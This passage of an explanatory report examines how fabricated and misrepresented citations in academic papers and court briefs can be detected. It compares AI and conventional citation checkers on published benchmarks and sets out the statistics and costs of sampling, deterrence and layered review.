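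İlter then read the bibliographies from the authors' source files and reviewed the doubtful entries by hand. He found 13 fabrications among 9,012 references, or 0.14%. Nine of the 13 mixed details of real papers with invented details. Two of those nine gave the real paper's correct arXiv number, so looking up the number would seem to confirm the reference. An automated comparison of author names flagged only two of the nine.

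### Planted errors in legal briefs

The most detailed test of legal checkers is LePhantomCite, the benchmark that Liu and colleagues built around their five classes of citation error. Of its 1,300 short excerpts, 1,000 come from federal appeal briefs filed between 2012 and 2021, and half of those excerpts contain planted errors. The other 300 are language models' statements of what a case decided, which the researchers checked against Westlaw. They set aside 390 of the 1,300 excerpts for the final test.

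Each model could take up to 30 steps per excerpt to search CourtListener and the web, open opinions, and search their text. OpenAI's GPT-5 found the most errors and used 15.3 steps on average. The researchers also tested Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, running Opus 4.8 with similar tools.

| | GPT-5 with search tools | Claude Code with Opus 4.8 |
|---|---|---|
| Precision | 40.8% | 76.1% |
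| Detection rate, all errors | 84.4% | 62.8% |
| Non-existent source | 100% | 93.5% |
| Mismatched name | 100% | 83.8% |
| False quotation | 95.2% | 71.7% |
| Unsupported claim | 83.2% | 66.4% |
| Wrong page | 52.8% | 3.6% |

Search tools made a large difference: GPT-5 found only 58.2% of the errors without them. Even with the tools, about six in ten of its flags were wrong, compared with about one in four for Claude Code. A court with plenty of clerks to check the flags might still prefer GPT-5's results, while a busy judge might prefer fewer, more reliable flags.

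GPT-5's perfect score on non-existent sources probably overstates how well it would catch citations invented by chatbots. The researchers created the test citations using names of law reports that don't exist, and chatbots usually invent something more plausible. The fake *Reynolds* citation in Hannah Payne's case, for example, pointed to a volume of Georgia's real law reports. GPT-5's score on mismatched names is more reassuring because those citations used real law reports and real case names.

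Running out of steps caused about 37% of GPT-5's misses, and it often wasted steps repeating searches that had already failed. A higher step limit should help, but the excerpts had a median of only two citations each, while the longest brief the researchers collected had over 1,000. Wrong page numbers were hard to catch because about a fifth of the opinions that the models retrieved had no page numbers or no usable text.

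The test set also included the 132 genuine citations for which CourtListener returned nothing. Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash flagged 87 of them as false, GPT-5 flagged 33 and Claude Code flagged 14. The weaker models seem to have treated a missing record as proof of fabrication, while the stronger ones usually checked other sources. GPT-5 confirmed 40 of the 132 that way and left another 33 undecided, which is the right answer when there isn't enough evidence to decide.

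OpenAI and Anthropic have released stronger models since these tests, but nobody appears to have published LePhantomCite results for them, so the figures may understate what a current model could find. Precision could easily be lower in practice, though, because errors are much rarer in ordinary briefs than in the benchmark.

### Does the source support the claim?

A checker that only tests whether a source exists will miss every misrepresentation of a real source. In *Is this Citation on Point?*, Bloomberg researcher Verma (2026) altered real citations from court opinions and briefs and asked 14 model configurations whether the cited text supported the claim. The configurations included newer models such as GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. If the citation gave a page number, the model received the text of that page.

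| What Verma changed | Found in court opinions | Found in briefs |
|---|---|---|
| Replaced the case with an unrelated one | 95% to 100% | 93% to 100% |
| Replaced it with another case cited in the same opinion | 74% to 93% | Not tested |
| Changed only the page number | 37% to 61% | 52% to 83% |

Replacing a cited case with another from the same opinion is probably closest to the misrepresentation that courts complain about, since both cases are real and deal with related law. The worst model missed about a quarter of these errors.

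Missing page numbers can't explain the poor results in the last row, because Verma supplied the text. The models tended to accept a page if it discussed the right topic. Even GPT-5.4, set to reason at length, missed 40% of the wrong pages in court opinions. Some of these misses may not be real errors, since a neighbouring page can support the same point. Three legal analysts who labelled a small sample agreed with Verma's labels only 84% to 88% of the time.

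Better detection usually came with more false alarms. In court opinions, GPT-4o found 61% of the wrong pages but also flagged 35% of the genuine citations. Claude Opus 4.6 flagged only 4% of the genuine citations but missed nearly two thirds of the wrong pages. Explicitly telling models to check the cited page helped them find more errors, but they also flagged more genuine citations.

Misrepresentation, where a real paper is cited for a claim it doesn't support, may become a larger share of the problem as drafting tools improve. Aaron Tay, a librarian at Singapore Management University, tested 100 references from AI tools that search the academic literature before writing, and found that these tools almost never invent references because they retrieve real papers. The remaining problems are misrepresentation and small errors copied from the index. Zhao and colleagues think misrepresentation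 is already more common than invented titles, and consider reliable detection an unsolved problem.

### Tools for academic references

*CiteAudit* (Shi, Sun and colleagues, 2026) describes one of the more elaborate academic checkers, built from five AI agents by researchers at the University of Notre Dame and Lehigh University. The first agent extracts each citation from the PDF, and the second compares it with references the system has already verified. If none is similar enough, the third searches the web and the fourth judges whether the details match. The fifth searches Google Scholar and publishers' sites, but only for citations that are still unresolved. Checking against verified references first saves time, but it might let through a fake that closely resembles a verified paper.

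The researchers tested CiteAudit and several rival tools on 467 faulty references and 2,889 genuine ones from real manuscripts. They counted a real paper cited with the wrong authors or venue as fake, so the 467 include citation errors as well as fabrications.

In *Detecting Hallucinated and Suspicious Citations*, Badalova and Mayr (2026), of the GESIS social science institute in Germany, compared five free tools built by others on 104 references from three documents. They had checked each reference by hand and found 33 with problems, ranging from invented papers to wrong identifiers.

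| Checker | Faulty references found | Genuine references flagged | Tested by |
|---|---|---|---|
| CiteAudit | 444 of 467 (95%) | 149 of 2,889 (5%) | Shi and colleagues |
| GPT-5.2 | 366 of 467 (78%) | 1,379 of 2,889 (48%) | Shi and colleagues |
| GPTZero | 338 of 467 (72%) | 1,358 of 2,889 (47%) | Shi and colleagues |
| RefChecker | 32 of 33 (97%) | 36 of 71 (51%) | Badalova and Mayr |
| CheckIfExist | 31 of 33 (94%) | 34 of 71 (48%) | Badalova and Mayr |
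| Hallucinator | 29 of 33 (88%) | 28 of 71 (39%) | Badalova and Mayr |
| HalRef | 24 of 33 (73%) | 53 of 71 (75%) | Badalova and Mayr |
| HalluCiteChecker | 18 of 33 (55%) | 20 of 71 (28%) | Badalova and Mayr |

CiteAudit looks best, but its own developers ran the test, and their figures have changed. The Decoder's *Hallucinated references are passing peer review at top AI conferences* reported on an earlier version of the paper, in which CiteAudit found all 467 faulty references and flagged only 100 genuine ones. The GESIS test is more independent but very small.

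Untidy references cause many of the false alarms. In the CiteAudit tests, GPT-5.2 flagged none of 3,586 genuine references taken from clean bibliographic database records, but it flagged almost half of the genuine references from real manuscripts, where details are often missing or inconsistent. A journal should therefore test a checker on its own submissions before relying on a published false alarm rate.

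Russinovich, Siva Kumar and Salem (2026) ran RefChecker on accepted conference papers and concluded in *Phantom References* that about one in twenty NeurIPS papers from 2025 had at least two references that were probably hallucinated. GPTZero had confirmed hallucinated citations in only about one in ninety papers from the same conference. GPTZero may have missed many, or RefChecker may have flagged some genuine references. The RefChecker team excluded minor faults such as a wrong year, so the 51% false alarm rate from the small GESIS test may not apply to their estimate.

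#### When looking things up makes a checker worse

*HALLMARK* (Kim, Brendel and Reizinger, 2026) compared language models on a benchmark of mostly synthetic errors in machine learning references. Working from memory, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.6 found 92% of the faulty references and flagged 16% of the genuine ones. DeepSeek-V3.2 found about as many but flagged 70% of the genuine ones.

Giving Sonnet 4.6 a lookup tool raised its detection rate to 99% but also raised its false alarm rate to 43%. The models tended to flag a reference as soon as one search failed, although Crossref, OpenAlex and arXiv each lack papers that the others have. When a conventional program checked every reference and passed only the uncertain ones to Sonnet 4.6, the combination still found 99% of the faulty references and flagged under 4% of the genuine ones. The researchers had developed the program alongside the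 benchmark, so they treat this result as a best case.

False alarm rates can also change over time. GPT-5.1, working from memory, flagged 41% of genuine papers from 2021 to 2023 and 76% of those from 2024 and 2025, many of which it had probably never seen in training. Claude Opus 4.7 flagged 7% of genuine references in May 2026 and 15% in September, although the researchers had requested the same model both times. A conference that tests its checker once can't assume the result will hold the following year.

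### Why most flags are false alarms

Fabricated references are rare enough that even a good checker produces mostly false alarms. Suppose a journal checks 1,000 references, of which 0.4% are fabricated, about the rate Zhao and colleagues estimated for arXiv in August 2025. If its checker catches 90% of fabricated references and wrongly flags 2% of real ones, it will flag about 4 fabricated references and 20 real ones.

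- Of the 4 fabricated references, it flags 4 × 0.90 = 3.6 on average.
- Of the 996 genuine references, it flags 996 × 0.02, or about 20.
- Precision is 3.6 ÷ (3.6 + 20), or about 15%.

About five in six flags are therefore wrong. For a detection rate d, a false alarm rate f and a prevalence p, the general formula is:

precision = dp ÷ (dp + f(1 − p))

In this example, finding every fabrication would raise precision only to about 17%, while halving the false alarm rate would raise it to about 27%. The next table applies the same calculation to published results, assuming each checker finds fabrications at the same rate as it found the faulty references in its test.

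| Checker and test | True flags per 1,000 references | False flags | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Example above | 3.6 | 20 | 15% |
| Program followed by Sonnet 4.6, Kim and colleagues | 4.0 | 37 | 10% |
| CiteAudit, Shi and colleagues | 3.8 | 51 | 7% |
| Sonnet 4.6 from memory, Kim and colleagues | 3.7 | 160 | 2% |
| RefChecker, Badalova and Mayr | 3.9 | 505 | 0.8% |

Researchers who check flags by hand have found similarly few fabrications. İlter reviewed 326 references and found that 13 (4%) were fabricated. In the study by Denny and colleagues, the share was 6%.

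If a checker wrongly flags 2% of genuine references, each independently, then a paper with 50 genuine references has a 1 − 0.98⁵⁰, or about 64%, chance of at least one false flag. A conference that automatically rejected every flagged paper would reject most honest papers with that many references. A person therefore has to confirm each flag before anyone is penalized, as ACL's chairs did in 2026.

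#### What confirmation costs

Confirming flags costs much more than running the software. Russinovich and colleagues put the cost of one large scan at about four cents a paper. If a person needs five minutes per flag, the 24 flags in the example take about two hours. Checking all 1,000 references by hand would take 83 hours, so the software saves nearly all of that time. With a false alarm rate of 50%, the person would have about 500 flags to check, and the software would save only about half the time.

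Five minutes may not be enough to check some flagged references, because the genuine ones that software can't find are often obscure. Denny and colleagues had a second person search databases, publishers' pages and the web before they called a reference hallucinated. İlter could judge 280 of his 326 references mostly from records his software had already collected, but had to search for the other 46 individually.

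A reviewer who checks only the references the software couldn't find will save time but may miss many fabrications. İlter's first automated pass classed 5 of the 13 fabrications as missing or mismatched. The other eight had titles that resembled those of real papers, so the software recorded them as partial matches. The reviewer may also start dismissing flags too quickly after a long run of false alarms, as people do when searching for rare targets.

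### Invented sources in the databases

Automated checks depend on the databases being right. Google Scholar lists some invented papers, and a checker that accepts any entry there would treat them as real. Such entries have become more common in all four collections that Zhao and colleagues studied.

Requiring at least three other mentions of a reference works while most invented references appear only once or twice. The rule will become less reliable if authors copy invented references from one another's reference lists, since one copied often enough could meet the requirement.

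Database errors can also make a genuine reference look false. Sakai and colleagues found that Semantic Scholar had cut off the end of a paper's title and that an author had cited the shortened version, which did not match the arXiv record. A checker could flag this reference even though the author had copied it from a respected database.

Legal checkers have a similar weakness. In one example from Liu and colleagues, GPT-5 could not find *Walters v. Benedict College* on CourtListener, so it searched the web and found a federal court document that cited the case. From this it correctly concluded that the citation was real, but the same reasoning could approve a fake case that a judge had already cited. In the California dog dispute, for instance, a checker could have found the invented *Marriage of Twigg* in a signed court order.

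Language models that check references from memory may be vulnerable too, because developers often train them on the same open-access papers that contain the invented references. A new model could therefore accept a fake reference because it appeared in the training data. A checker would be safer if it accepted as proof only the source itself or a record from the publisher or court that issued it, and sent every other reference to a person. People would then have more references to check, especially in American law, where the only full copy of a genuine opinion may be in a commercial database.

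## How much must be checked, and what does it cost?

A reviewing body that can't check every reference can check a random sample. But fabrications are rare, so most samples of a manageable size will contain none.

### The chance that a sample finds something

Suppose a share p of the papers in a large collection contain a fabricated reference, and a journal picks n papers at random and checks every reference in them. Each paper is clean with probability 1 − p, so all n are clean with probability (1 − p)ⁿ. The chance of finding at least one affected paper is therefore:

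chance of a find = 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

FSIS's *Number of Samples Required to Detect Violations with Predefined Probabilities* (2020) gives the same formula for American food inspectors.

In early 2026, about one biomedical paper in 277 had a fabricated reference, according to the Lancet audit that Retraction Watch covered. At that rate, a journal that fully checked 100 papers would have about a 30% chance of finding at least one such paper. It would need to check 829 papers for a 95% chance, which means over 41,000 lookups at 50 references per paper.

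This assumes that checkers never miss anything. If they catch only a share d of the affected papers they check, p in the formula becomes p × d. Checkers who catch half would need to check about 1,659 papers.

| Papers | Share affected | Papers needed for a 95% chance | If checks find only half |
|---|---|---|---|
| Biomedical papers, early 2026 | 1 in 277 | 829 | 1,659 |
| EMNLP 2025 | 3.7% | 80 | 161 |
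| Submissions to one politics journal, January 2026 | 25% | 11 | 23 |

The last row comes from an interview with an editor of the *Review of International Political Economy* in *The growing problem of hallucinated citations* (Naddaf and Quill, 2026). She had rejected a quarter of about 100 submissions that month because of fake references. The figure of 829 is probably too high, since the Lancet audit could not catch most invented references.

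Sampling from a single document works differently, because each reference the checker clears leaves fewer places for a fake to be. If a document has N references, K of them fake, and the checker looks up n, then:

chance of a find = 1 − C(N − K, n) ÷ C(N, n)

Here C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b items from a. With one fake, the formula simplifies to n ÷ N.

| Fakes among 50 references | Chance that 10 checks find at least one | Checks needed for a 90% chance |
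|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20% | 45 |
| 3 | 49.6% | 27 |
| 10 | 92% | 10 |

Spot checks are therefore good at exposing a document with many fake references but poor at finding a single fake. If the checker recognises a fake only half the time, checking ten of 50 references finds a single fake 10% of the time, and checking all 50 finds it 50% of the time.

### A few documents fully, or many lightly?

Fabricated references are mostly spread thinly across papers. Zhao and colleagues found that the share of arXiv papers in which up to 10% of references were unmatchable rose by 3.6 percentage points over their study period, while the share in which at least half were unmatchable rose by only 0.1 points.

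Suppose a journal can do 5,000 lookups, each paper has 50 references, and one paper in 277 is affected. The journal could check every reference in 100 papers, or ten references in each of 500.

| Fakes in each affected paper | Chance of a find, 100 papers fully | Chance of a find, 500 papers lightly |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 30% | 30% |
| 3 | 30% | 59% |
| 10 | 30% | 81% |

When each affected paper has only one fake, the two plans are equally likely to find a fake. Light checks do better when fakes cluster in the same papers, because a few lookups are enough to expose such a paper and the journal can check five times as many papers.

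Passing a light check is poor evidence that a particular document is clean, though. A paper with one fake among 50 references passes a check of ten random references four times out of five. A judge about to sign a proposed order needs to know whether that order cites an invented case, so somebody should look up every citation in it. A journal that mainly wants to know how common fabrication is, or wants all its authors to expect some scrutiny, should check a few references in each of many papers.

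The two approaches also work well together. If a light check finds a fake reference, the checker should check the rest of that document, since whoever failed to verify one reference may not have verified the others. Sakai and colleagues instead stopped at the first hallucinated citation in each paper, which was enough because they were only counting affected papers.

Light checks also save less when each document takes a lot of work to open. An audit inspector who has spent days getting access to a file and learning about the company might as well check more of it.

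### Random or risk-based selection

A checker can find more fabrications by checking the documents that look most suspicious. Naddaf and Quill describe how Grounded AI, which sells citation-checking software, randomly sampled more than 4,000 publications that five large publishers released in 2025. Its software gave each one a risk score based on how many references had serious problems and how much those problems resembled typical AI errors. Journalists at *Nature* then checked the 100 most suspicious publications by hand.

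Of the 100 publications, 65 had at least one invalid reference, 22 were false alarms, and 13 remained unresolved. If those 65 were the only affected publications in the whole sample, a random 100 would have contained only one or two of them.

The 65% isn't the share of all publications with invalid references, but because the original sample was random, dividing 65 by about 4,000 gives a rough minimum for that share of 1.6%. Naddaf and Quill extrapolated from this to more than 110,000 affected publications in 2025. The true number could be higher, because the software flagged a few hundred more publications as having some risk of hallucinated references, and nobody checked those by hand.

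Risk-based selection tends to find fabrications that resemble past ones, so a new kind can go undetected for a long time. It can also be unfair. Zhao and colleagues found that senior authors on arXiv papers with hallucinated references had published 62% fewer papers before 2023 than comparable authors. A journal that concentrated on newcomers would find more fabricated references per check, but newcomers would also face most of the false alarms, and established authors would learn that nobody was checking their references.

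A reviewing body should therefore keep some of its checks random. If it fully checks 400 randomly chosen papers and finds 8 affected, it can estimate that 2% of papers are affected, with a plausible range of about 0.9% to 3.9%. It can then tell whether the problem is growing, which it can't do by counting suspicious papers if the way of choosing them keeps changing.

According to Grounded AI's chief executive, the company's software flags about ten times as many citations in submissions as in published papers. He takes this as a sign that publishers catch many fakes, although some of those submissions are probably rejected for other reasons. Either way, a journal is likely to find more fabrications per lookup if it checks citations at submission rather than after publication.

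He, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding before verifying*, suggest also choosing which citations to check by how much an error would matter. They would start with citations that support a paper's main conclusions, its numbers or its choice of method, or that could affect decisions outside science. This makes sense because an invented source for a drug dose can do far more harm than one for a remark in the introduction.

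### How much error is tolerable?

Auditors usually decide in advance the highest error rate they could accept, called the tolerable rate. They then take a sample large enough to show that the true rate is probably lower. An earlier PCAOB rule told them to base the sample size on the tolerable rate, the rate they expected to find, and the risk they would accept of trusting a company's controls too much. PCAOB's *AS 2315* separates that risk from the risk of trusting the controls too little, which mainly wastes the auditor's time.

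According to an audit guide from HUD (2011), the American housing department, an auditor who expects no errors and wants 90% confidence typically needs to check 48 items if the tolerable error rate is 5%, or 23 if it is 10%. A table in McGraw Hill's *EXHIBIT EB.1 Sample Evaluation Table for 5 Percent Risk of Overreliance* covers stricter cases. If 300 items contain no errors, an auditor can be 95% confident that the error rate is at most 1%, as with the delivery robot's 300 genuine trials. If one of the 300 is wrong, the limit rises to 1.6%.

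The earlier sampling formula also works in reverse. A journal that checked 829 random papers and found no fabrication could say with 95% confidence that fewer than one paper in 277 was affected. If its checkers would have caught only half of the affected papers, it could say only that fewer than about one in 138 was affected.

A tolerable rate of 5% may be reasonable for missing signatures on forms, but in a court ruling it would allow one in every twenty citations to be invented, which is far too many. A court that won't accept even one invented citation has to check them all, because sampling can't give it enough assurance.

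Random sampling is more useful for deciding how closely to check a source of documents. A law firm could check 300 random citations from a new drafting tool and, if all were genuine, decide to check routine internal memos less closely. The firm would need to repeat the test after each update to the tool, because the old sample is weak evidence about a new model.

### What a check costs

Nobody seems to have published a measured time for checking one citation by hand. The closest figure comes from *Rethinking the Evaluation of LLM Fact-Checkers* (2026), in which three people in Japan checked 1,952 claims against web pages in a total of 294 hours, or about three minutes per person for each claim. The researchers had already collected up to ten pages for each claim, so someone who also has to find the source would probably need longer.

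| Method | What it covers | Time or cost |
|---|---|---|
| Person with web pages supplied | One factual claim | About 3 minutes |
| HalluCiteChecker on a laptop | Whether one cited title exists | 0.14 seconds |
| He and colleagues' system | Whether one source supports a claim | 1.1 to 1.2 cents |
| Commercial legal database | One search | Up to $100 |

In *HalluCiteChecker* (2026), Sakai, Kamigaito and Watanabe timed their free tool on 100 conference papers. It took about seven seconds per paper on a MacBook Pro and 35 seconds on the slowest of three computers. It runs offline, so reviewers can check a confidential manuscript without uploading it. However, it missed nearly half of the faulty references in the GESIS test.

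Checking whether a source supports a claim costs more. In the system by He and colleagues, most of the expense comes from giving a language model the full text of every cited paper. Checking 10,000 citations would cost $110 to $122, which a publisher could probably afford. This excludes the cost of access to the papers and of the experts who should review what the system flags.

Legal searches can be much more expensive. Liu and colleagues cite a 2023 figure of up to $100 per query for commercial databases. At the maximum, looking up 40 cases would cost $4,000. The official database of American federal court records also charges, but by the page. Lawyers with a suitable subscription are much better off. *Cite Checking to Find Hallucinated Cases Deemed Insufficient* (Berman, 2026) quotes *Dec v. Mullin*, a March 2026 decision in which the Seventh Circuit reminded lawyers that they can submit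 a whole brief to Westlaw or LexisNexis and have its citations checked.

Software can save time on larger tasks too. In *FactReview* (2026), ten graduate students reviewed papers with and without an AI system that checks a paper's claims. With the system, they took an average of 24.8 minutes per paper instead of 95.6 and found 9.4 issues instead of 5.6. The model calls cost $3.20 per paper, but the average total was $14.40 for papers where the system also completed an experiment. A safety regulator might spend much more to rerun a test, especially one that needs physical equipment.

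At a large conference, checking even just the flagged citations takes a lot of work. Naddaf and Quill report that GPTZero screened more than 700,000 citations before ICLR 2026 and flagged 9,000 for people to check. At the five minutes per flag assumed earlier, checking them would have taken 750 hours, compared with over 58,000 hours to look up every citation by hand.

### When a check pays for itself

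A check is worth doing if the harm it can be expected to prevent is greater than its cost. For a single citation:

p × d × H > c + r × a

The left side is the chance that the citation is fabricated (p), times the chance that the check catches it (d), times the harm avoided by catching it (H). On the right, c is the cost of running the check, r is the share of citations it flags, and a is the cost for a person to deal with each flag. The break-even harm, the smallest H that justifies the check, is (c + r × a) ÷ (p × d).

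For the next table, we assume that 0.4% of citations are fabricated and that every method catches 90% of them. We also assume that a person costs $60 an hour and takes five minutes to check each citation, and that the software costs one cent per citation.

| Method | Cost per citation | Break-even harm |
|---|---|---|
| Person checks everything | $5.00 | $1,400 |
| Software with a 2% false alarm rate, person confirms flags | $0.13 | $35 |
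| Software with a 50% false alarm rate, person confirms flags | $2.52 | $700 |

Using good software first therefore makes checking worthwhile even when a fabrication would do little harm. False alarms also take up the time of the people whose work is flagged. If an author needs half an hour to answer each flag, at the same $60 an hour, the $35 in the second row rises to about $230.

*Building verifiable databases at scale from the chemical literature* (2025) reports a similar calculation for software that extracts chemical reactions from published figures. Even when people reviewed every result, the software saved about 24 minutes and cost 11 cents per figure, so it was cheaper than manual work at any wage above 28 cents an hour.

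The harm from fabrication is much harder to estimate than the cost of checking. A false reference in a physics paper may waste a reader's afternoon, while one in a medical review could affect how doctors treat patients. In law, sanctions give some idea of what a fabrication costs the person who files it. UIC Law Library's *Flood of AI-Related Sanctions Persist* describes an Alabama case in which a lawyer had to pay over $55,000 of the other side's fees.

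Suppose a lawyer can verify a brief's 40 citations for $200. If skipping the check could lead to a $55,000 award, checking is worth the money when the chance of that award is above about one in 275. If the likely penalty is only $3,000, the median in Vaquill's figures, the chance would have to be above one in 15. These calculations leave out the harm to the lawyer's reputation and the time lost by the judge and the other side, so a lawyer who considers only the likely penalty will check too little.

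### Can a low inspection rate deter fabrication?

In 1968 the economist Gary Becker argued that people considering an offence compare what they would gain with the penalty multiplied by their chance of receiving it. If this is right, a court or journal could deter fabrication by inspecting only a few documents, as long as the penalties were large and everybody knew about them.

A lawyer with an unchecked AI draft faces a penalty (F) only if the draft contains a fake (with probability q), the court inspects the brief (s), and the inspection finds the fake (d). If verifying the brief costs C, a lawyer who cares only about money will verify it when:

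q × s × d × F > C

If 10% of unchecked AI drafts contain a fake, an inspection finds it 90% of the time, and verifying costs $200, then with a $3,000 penalty the court would have to inspect about 74% of briefs to make verification worthwhile for the filer. That share falls to about 10% with a $22,000 penalty and about 4% with a $55,000 penalty.

Inspectors respond to incentives as well. Game theorists model this as an inspection game, in which one player decides whether to follow a rule and the other decides whether to spend resources on an inspection. If every lawyer verified, the court would gain nothing by inspecting and would stop. Lawyers would then have no reason to verify, and fabrication would return. In equilibrium, lawyers skip verification just often enough to make inspections worth the resources they take.

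Suppose catching a fake saves the court $2,000 and inspecting a brief costs $20. With the other assumptions unchanged, inspecting an unverified brief is worth 0.10 × 0.90 × $2,000 = $180 on average, so the game settles with about one lawyer in nine ($20/$180) skipping verification. Raising the penalty doesn't change that share, because the court responds by inspecting less. Cheaper inspections do reduce it. If an inspection cost $200, the court would not inspect even if nobody verified.

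A court can avoid this trap by committing to an inspection rate in advance and keeping to it even when inspections find nothing. For example, it could announce that clerks will check every citation in a random 10% of briefs and that the penalty for an invented case will be at least $25,000. Under these assumptions, a lawyer who understood the rule would verify every brief.

#### Why sanctions haven't stopped it

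Court filings with invented citations have kept increasing despite predictions that sanctions would make people more careful. Liu and colleagues quote an Indiana federal court, which complained in February 2025 that "lesser sanctions have been insufficient to deter the conduct". The law firm Steptoe argues that modest fines did not slow the spread, and reports that courts are turning to harsher ones.

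This is weaker evidence against deterrence than it seems. Far more people now use AI to write filings, so the number of bad ones could grow even if sanctions made each person more careful. The slowdown in Charlotin's count during 2026 doesn't prove that sanctions work either, since better models may explain it.

Courts also haven't really tried Becker's approach. Penalties vary widely, and no court appears to inspect a fixed share of briefs. Judge Marina Garcia Marmolejo, whose docket is one of the busiest in the United States, wrote that "there are scant resources to spare ferreting out erroneous AI citations", Bloomberg Government reports. A lawyer who knows this could reasonably expect a low chance of being caught. EMNLP 2026 comes closer to Becker's conditions, since it promised to check every reference and announced the penalties beforehand.

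The more serious objection is that careless people don't make these calculations. Liu and colleagues point to court decisions which found that people without lawyers often don't know AI can invent cases. Such a person believes q is zero, so no penalty is large enough to make verification seem worthwhile. Warning them about the risk when they file would probably do more good than a larger fine.

Lawyers are harder to excuse, since the problem has been widely known since 2023. Some have told courts that they lacked the time to check. This fits Becker's theory fairly well, because checking takes up a busy lawyer's time, and a larger or more certain penalty should make checking a higher priority. But the theory doesn't easily explain Tom Withers's lead lawyer, who again failed to check, even after apologising to a court, and must have known the risk.

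Large penalties can also deter people from using AI at all. Liu and colleagues worry that people without lawyers will give it up if they face heavy sanctions and have no reliable way to check citations. They may have the most to gain from AI, because many can't afford a lawyer. Courts could reduce this problem by giving them a free citation checker to use before they file, which would also make verification easier for everyone else.

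## Does a second or third layer of review catch what the first missed?

If a reviewing body can't do one thorough check, several weaker ones can match it, but only if the later layers catch what the earlier ones miss.

### The arithmetic of layers

If three layers of review each catch half of the fabrications that reach them, and a fabrication that gets past one layer is no harder for the next to catch, then 0.5 × 0.5 × 0.5, or 12.5%, of fabrications escape all three.

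Now suppose that 40% of fabrications are invisible to every layer, perhaps because nobody opens the database that would expose them. Each layer finds five sixths of the other 60%, so it still finds half of the total when it works alone. But the share that escapes all three is now:

0.40 + 0.60 × (1/6)³ = 0.403, or about 40%

If b is the share of fabrications in the blind spot, v is each layer's detection rate for the rest, and k is the number of layers, then:

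escape rate = b + (1 − b)(1 − v)ᵏ

| Layers | Escape rate, no blind spot | Escape rate, 40% blind spot |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | 50% |
| 2 | 25% | 41.7% |
| 3 | 12.5% | 40.3% |
| 10 | 0.1% | 40.0% |

A layer's detection rate on unreviewed material therefore doesn't show how much it adds after earlier layers have done their review. In the blind-spot example, the second layer would find half of all fabrications by itself but finds only a sixth of those the first layer missed.

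Comparing the two layers' results won't reveal the blind spot either. Statisticians can estimate an unknown total from two independent searches by multiplying the two counts and dividing by the number of items on both lists. In the example, each layer finds 50 of the 100 fabrications, and about 42 are on both lists. The estimate is 50 × 50 ÷ 42, or about 60, which leaves out the 40 fabrications in the blind spot. A seeded test avoids this problem.

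In scientific publishing, many papers go through a preprint server's screening and then a journal's review. Zhao and colleagues estimated that 78.8% of non-existent references get past arXiv's moderators, and that 85.3% of those in a set of bioRxiv preprints remain in the published article. Multiplying these figures suggests that about 67% would get through both layers, but this is only an illustration because the figures come from different archives and samples. If both described the same papers, multiplying them would be correct even if moderators and journals tended to miss the same references, because the journal figure would cover only references that moderators had let through.

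### Programs that failed together

Software engineers tested the assumption of independence in the 1980s. In N-version programming, several teams write the same program separately, and a computer runs all the versions and accepts the majority's answer. The method is most useful if the versions fail on different inputs.

For *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (1986), John Knight and Nancy Leveson had 27 students at two universities write a program for a simple anti-missile system. The students worked from the same specification and were told not to discuss it with each other. Each program had to pass 200 tests and then ran on a million more.

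The programs were very reliable, with an average failure rate of 0.07%, and six never failed. But two or more programs failed together on 1,255 of the million tests, about ten times the roughly 126 expected if they had failed independently. On two tests, eight programs failed at once. Students at different universities had made the same mistakes. Four of them, for instance, assumed that comparing the cosines of two angles was equivalent to comparing the angles, which gave wrong answers in borderline cases because the computer rounded the numbers.

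Algirdas Avizienis of UCLA, a leading supporter of the method, objected that the students had followed a "casual programming process" and that a more rigorous one would have removed most of the faults. In *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment*, Knight and Leveson answered that their programs had failed less often than those in the UCLA experiments that reported failure rates. They also cited a NASA study that had reached the same conclusion about independence, using 20 programs developed by a process close to the one Avizienis recommended.

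Using several programs still helped a great deal. Groups of three that decided by majority vote failed on about 40 inputs per million, compared with 700 for a single program. Based on the individual failure counts, groups of three would have failed on only about one input per million if their programs had failed independently.

In *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents*, Ron, Baudry and Monperrus (2026) repeated the experiment with 48 programs written by AI agents. Two or more programs failed on 429 of a million inputs, compared with the 115 expected if they had failed independently. Using agents from different companies didn't prevent shared failures. Among pairs of faulty programs written by different agent systems, 87 of 158 failed on exactly the same inputs, often because both had calculated the wrong circle around three points.

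Majority voting among three of these programs cut the average number of failures from 387 to 131. Much of the gain came from outvoting a single very faulty program, which had caused more than half of all the failures.

In review, unlike in voting, one objection can be enough to stop a fabrication. But both experiments suggest that some problems are hard for nearly everyone, even people who never speak to each other.

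### Double-checking medicines

Hospitals often require a second nurse to check a medicine before a patient receives it. In *Associations between double-checking and medication administration errors* (2021), observers watched 298 nurses give 5,140 doses in a children's hospital. The rules required a double-check for 3,563 of the doses, and the nurses nearly always did one. But only 36 of these checks (1%) were independent. In 92.5% of cases, one nurse had shared information that could influence the other.

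When the rules required a double-check, the observers found no significant link between checking and errors. The odds of an error were 11% lower with a check, but the plausible range was from 35% lower to 21% higher. When checking was optional, nurses asked for it on 416 of 1,577 doses, and the odds of an error were 29% lower on those doses.

The study wasn't a randomised trial, and nurses who ask for an optional check may be more careful to begin with. They may also take the check more seriously because they want to know the answer. Only 36 checks were independent, too few to show whether independence would have helped.

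*Oncology nurses' beliefs and attitudes towards the double-check of chemotherapy medications* cites an older comparison that found 2.12 errors per 1,000 doses with double-checking and 2.98 without, though the researchers who ran it doubted that the difference mattered clinically. At the children's hospital, a check took 6.4 minutes on average. If checks took that long in the older study, preventing one error would have required about 124 hours of checking.

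The wider evidence is weak. *Analysis of omission of antimicrobial doses in Intensive Care Units* cites a systematic review that found too little evidence to say whether double-checking lowers error rates, partly because most studies had not established whether the checks were independent. In *Opioid Room of Horrors*, a simulation with planted errors, doctors, nurses and healthcare assistants typically carried out only one of the seven steps in a double-check. According to *Nurses' Adherence to Double-Checking*, a record of a completed check doesn't show that anyone thought independently.

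### Can another layer make things worse?

The political scientist Scott Sagan argued in *The Problem of Redundancy Problem* (2004) that adding guards to nuclear sites could make the sites less secure. An extra guard might be working for the attackers, guards might rely on each other to do the work, and managers who feel safer might take more risks. In another of his examples, described in Institutional Investor's *Fail safe operations failing to be safe*, extra engines protect an aircraft against engine failure, but any of them could explode and bring it down.

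A reviewer who uses AI can add fabrications as well as miss them. In *Fitch*, the fabrications came from a law clerk's AI-assisted draft.

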